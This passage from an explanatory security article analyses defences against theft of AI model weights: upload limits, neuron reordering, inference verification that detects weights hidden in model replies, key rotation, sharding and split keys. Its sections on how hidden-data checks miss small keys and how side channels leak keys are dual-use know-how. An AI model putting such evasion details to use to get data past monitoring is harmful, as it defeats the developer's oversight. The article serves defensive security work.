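Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights and help the company spot and block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It gave no figure for the limits.

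In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed these controls first among ten that protect its "multi-terabyte model weights". It also said its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new methods. A blog commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes the published version lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the upload limit works.

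An upload limit adds little protection against a side-channel leak, because the leak is usually slower than the limit. At ÆPIC Leak's careful setting, one core leaks about 29 megabytes per day. A thousand cores would leak about 29 gigabytes per day. A daily limit of 10 gigabytes would slow that leak, but a limit of 1,000 gigabytes would not.

The limit matters more if a remote thief can read memory directly, because the theft is then no longer slowed by a side channel's leakage rate. Such a thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them, as Brown and colleagues showed, so a developer should calculate the limit from the compressed size. The limit is useless against a thief who runs the data centre and can carry the weights out on a disk.

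### Reordering the weights during a slow theft

Greenblatt also suggests regularly changing the order of the model's neurons. If a program swaps two neurons in a layer and moves their connections with them, the model gives the same answers, but many of its weights are now in different places.

Reordering the model's neurons regularly could make a slow leak much less useful. At ÆPIC Leak's fast setting, one core would need about 6,600 days to leak a terabyte. If the operator reordered the neurons every day, the thief would have about 6,600 pieces from differently ordered versions of the model and would have to work out how they fit together. Greenblatt says the reordering is very fast. A thief might still be able to match overlapping pieces, and the proposal includes no test of how hard that would be.

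### Checking replies for hidden weights

An attacker who controls an inference server can hide weights in ordinary replies, for example by choosing between synonyms. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by checking whether the model would have produced those replies.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one using random numbers, which the software calculates from a starting number called a seed. In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, reply and seed. An isolated server takes a random sample of these records and runs a trusted copy of the model over each one, calculating the probabilities at every position in the reply in a single pass. It then recreates the random numbers from the seed to find which token an honest server would have picked at each position.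 Checking a finished reply is several times more efficient than generating it.

If the calculation always gave exactly the same result, any difference would expose the attacker. In practice, graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. At about 2 percent of positions, this can change which token the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore score each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it, given normal rounding differences. If the check would accept A different tokens at a position, an attacker can hide at most

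log₂ A

bits there. One acceptable token leaves no room for hidden data, and two leave room for one bit.

They tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check cut the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum. For a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes per day, that would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200 days. These figures are conservative because they are based on the assumption that the attacker's outside accomplice knows the seed and the model's probabilities.

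The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract, but as 10⁻² percent (one in 10,000) in the main text. The rate applies to individual tokens. If false alarms are independent, a 500-token reply has about a 5 percent chance of at least one at the lower rate, while nearly every reply of that length would have one at 1 percent. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to combine the scores into an alarm.

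The method works only if the records and the checking server are secure. It also assumes the attacker has no side channels, so it covers data hidden in replies but not the leaks that SGX attacks exploit.

### Why a key still gets out

A token can carry at most about 16 bits. At 0.5 percent of that, or 0.08 bits per token, an attacker could hide a 32-byte (256-bit) key in about 3,200 tokens, which would fit in seven 500-token replies.

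Random checks catch someone stealing weights because the theft takes so many replies. If 1 percent of replies contain hidden data, checking 460 gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. But a key fits in a single reply, and the attacker might not even need to hide it. If the server checks one reply in 100, there is a 99 percent chance that it won't check the one with the key. Even a check that finds the key comes too late unless the company holds back each reply until it passes.

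*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a company can check after every reply without building up false alarms. On four models, it quickly detected simulated attackers who didn't know the seed. Some who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte key takes about 8,500 tokens, or about 34 in each of the 250 replies. The paper concludes that such low rates could slow bulk theft enough but "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets".

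### When an upload limit helps after a key theft

An upload limit can still protect the weights after an attacker steals the encryption key if every copy of the encrypted file is behind the limit. At 10 gigabytes per day, copying a terabyte would take at least 100 days, compared with 13 minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second link. The delay gives the developer time to notice the copying.

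The limit can't help if the encrypted file is already on an outside host, such as a backup service or a customer's server. The thief can copy the file from there and then needs to get only a small key out of the main servers, past the limit. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who copies an encrypted backup.

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic allows developers to keep the encrypted weights in less secure storage. This is convenient but gives up the protection that the weights' size offers. A developer who also keeps the encrypted file behind an upload limit still has some protection if the key leaks.

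A thief with a stolen data-encryption key would still need the encrypted file, and access controls can make it harder to get. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and it blocks users from copying weights to storage outside its own systems. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid.

These controls slow down staff, and they can't keep the file from a cloud operator or customer whose servers have to load it. The evidence that they work is Anthropic's own description, and no test results have been published.

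### Replacing keys and limiting access to them

The developer can limit how long a stolen data-encryption key is useful by regularly re-encrypting the weights under a new key and deleting the old copies. The stolen key won't decrypt a copy the thief obtains after the change, but it will still decrypt any copy the thief already has.

A side channel can leak a key faster than a developer can re-encrypt the weights with a new one. ÆPIC Leak extracted a 16-byte key in 1.35 seconds on average, while encrypting a terabyte at 5 gigabytes per second takes more than three minutes. Re-encryption takes little computation, but finding and deleting every old copy, including backups, may be difficult.

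Rinberg and colleagues recommend replacing keys when a model moves from training to serving, but neither they nor Pattern Labs and Anthropic measured how much this helps. The break-in at the Secret Network, which had never changed its master secret, shows the harm that can come from keeping the same key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This gives someone with a forged attestation fewer chances to request the key, but a server that crashes can't reload the model until the broker is back online.

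A hardware key store uses keys without releasing them, so it can protect the broker's master key. It can't protect a data-encryption key that has already reached a leaking enclave, or stop an administrator from changing the broker's rules.

A developer can guard against a cloud company's administrators by running the broker on its own machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the developer must then secure a connection over an outside network and write its own code for protecting keys and checking attestations, and that a mistake in this code could let a thief in.

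### Using more than one key

Giving each machine its own data-encryption key has the same weakness as using a different key at each site, because every copy is a complete model. The main benefits are that the developer can tell which copy a stolen key belongs to and doesn't have to encrypt all the others again. However, the developer needs a separate encrypted file for each machine, which comes to 13 terabytes for 13 copies of a 1-terabyte model.

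A developer could instead divide the weights into parts, called shards, and encrypt each with its own key. With 16 shards, a thief who steals one key gets a sixteenth of the model. This works against an attacker who has broken into a single machine, as long as that machine receives only the key for its own shard. An attacker who controls every machine can steal all 16 keys, which would take about 22 seconds at 1.35 seconds each.

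To make that theft take a year, the developer would need about 23 million keys, each covering about 43 kilobytes of a 1-terabyte model. The enclave would also have to fetch each key separately from the broker, because a master key that could generate them all would be as easy to steal as any other key.

Using a few dozen keys is much easier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt only about 64 gibibytes in one message, so a terabyte of weights has to be split into at least 15 pieces anyway. Giving each piece its own key adds little work.

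Another option is to split one key between two parties. The developer chooses a random number k₁ as long as the key k and calculates

k₂ = k ⊕ k₁

One broker stores k₁ and another stores k₂. An attacker can't learn anything about the key from either number alone, so breaking into one broker isn't enough. The protection fails if one administrator can get into both. The enclave also has to combine the numbers before it can decrypt the weights, and a side channel can then leak the whole key. Both brokers have to be working whenever a server loads the model.

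### Recovering after a processor patch

If a flaw could have exposed a machine's attestation key, the machine needs a patch and a new attestation key, and the broker has to stop accepting the old one. The developer also has to replace every data-encryption key that a vulnerable machine received, because the thief may have copied the key while it was in use.

A broker that rejects old attestation keys can put unpatched servers out of service for weeks, but accepting those keys risks a theft like that of the Blu-ray keys. Even a broker that rejects them is exposed while a flaw remains secret or the vendor still reports vulnerable machines as trusted, as Intel did after ÆPIC Leak.

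A list of approved machines provides some protection during this time, though not against the operator of a machine on the list. The developer has to register every server and update the list whenever it replaces hardware. If the model runs on graphics processors, the developer also has to record which server each one belongs to, to prevent the kind of borrowed attestation that *TEE.fail* demonstrated.

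### Defences against each kind of theft

| Defence | Slow bulk leak | Key theft | Open reading of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload limit | Helps only if many cores leak at once | Can't stop the key, but slows copying of an encrypted file kept behind the limit | Slows a remote thief, but not the operator |
| Checking replies for hidden data | Helps only if many cores leak at once | Can't reliably stop the key | Slows a thief who sends the weights out in replies |
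| Reordering the neurons | Makes the pieces harder to fit together | No effect | Little effect, because the thief can copy everything between changes |
| Restricting access to the encrypted file | No effect | Makes the key useless to a thief who can't get the file | No effect |
| Replacing the data-encryption key | No effect | Protects later copies, but not those already taken | No effect |
| Keeping the broker offline | No effect | Reduces the chances to use a forged attestation | No effect |
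| Hardware key store | No effect | Protects the master key only | No effect |
| Separate key for each machine | No effect | The key opens only one copy, but that copy is complete | No effect |
| Separate key for each shard | No effect | The thief needs every key to get the whole model | No effect |
| Key split between two brokers | No effect | Stops theft from one broker, but not from the enclave | No effect |
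| List of approved machines | No effect | Stops forgeries made with keys from other machines | No effect |
| Patch, then new attestation and data-encryption keys | Stops the leak if the patch works | Stops further use of stolen attestation keys, but can't protect files already copied | Can stop software attacks, but not Battering RAM |
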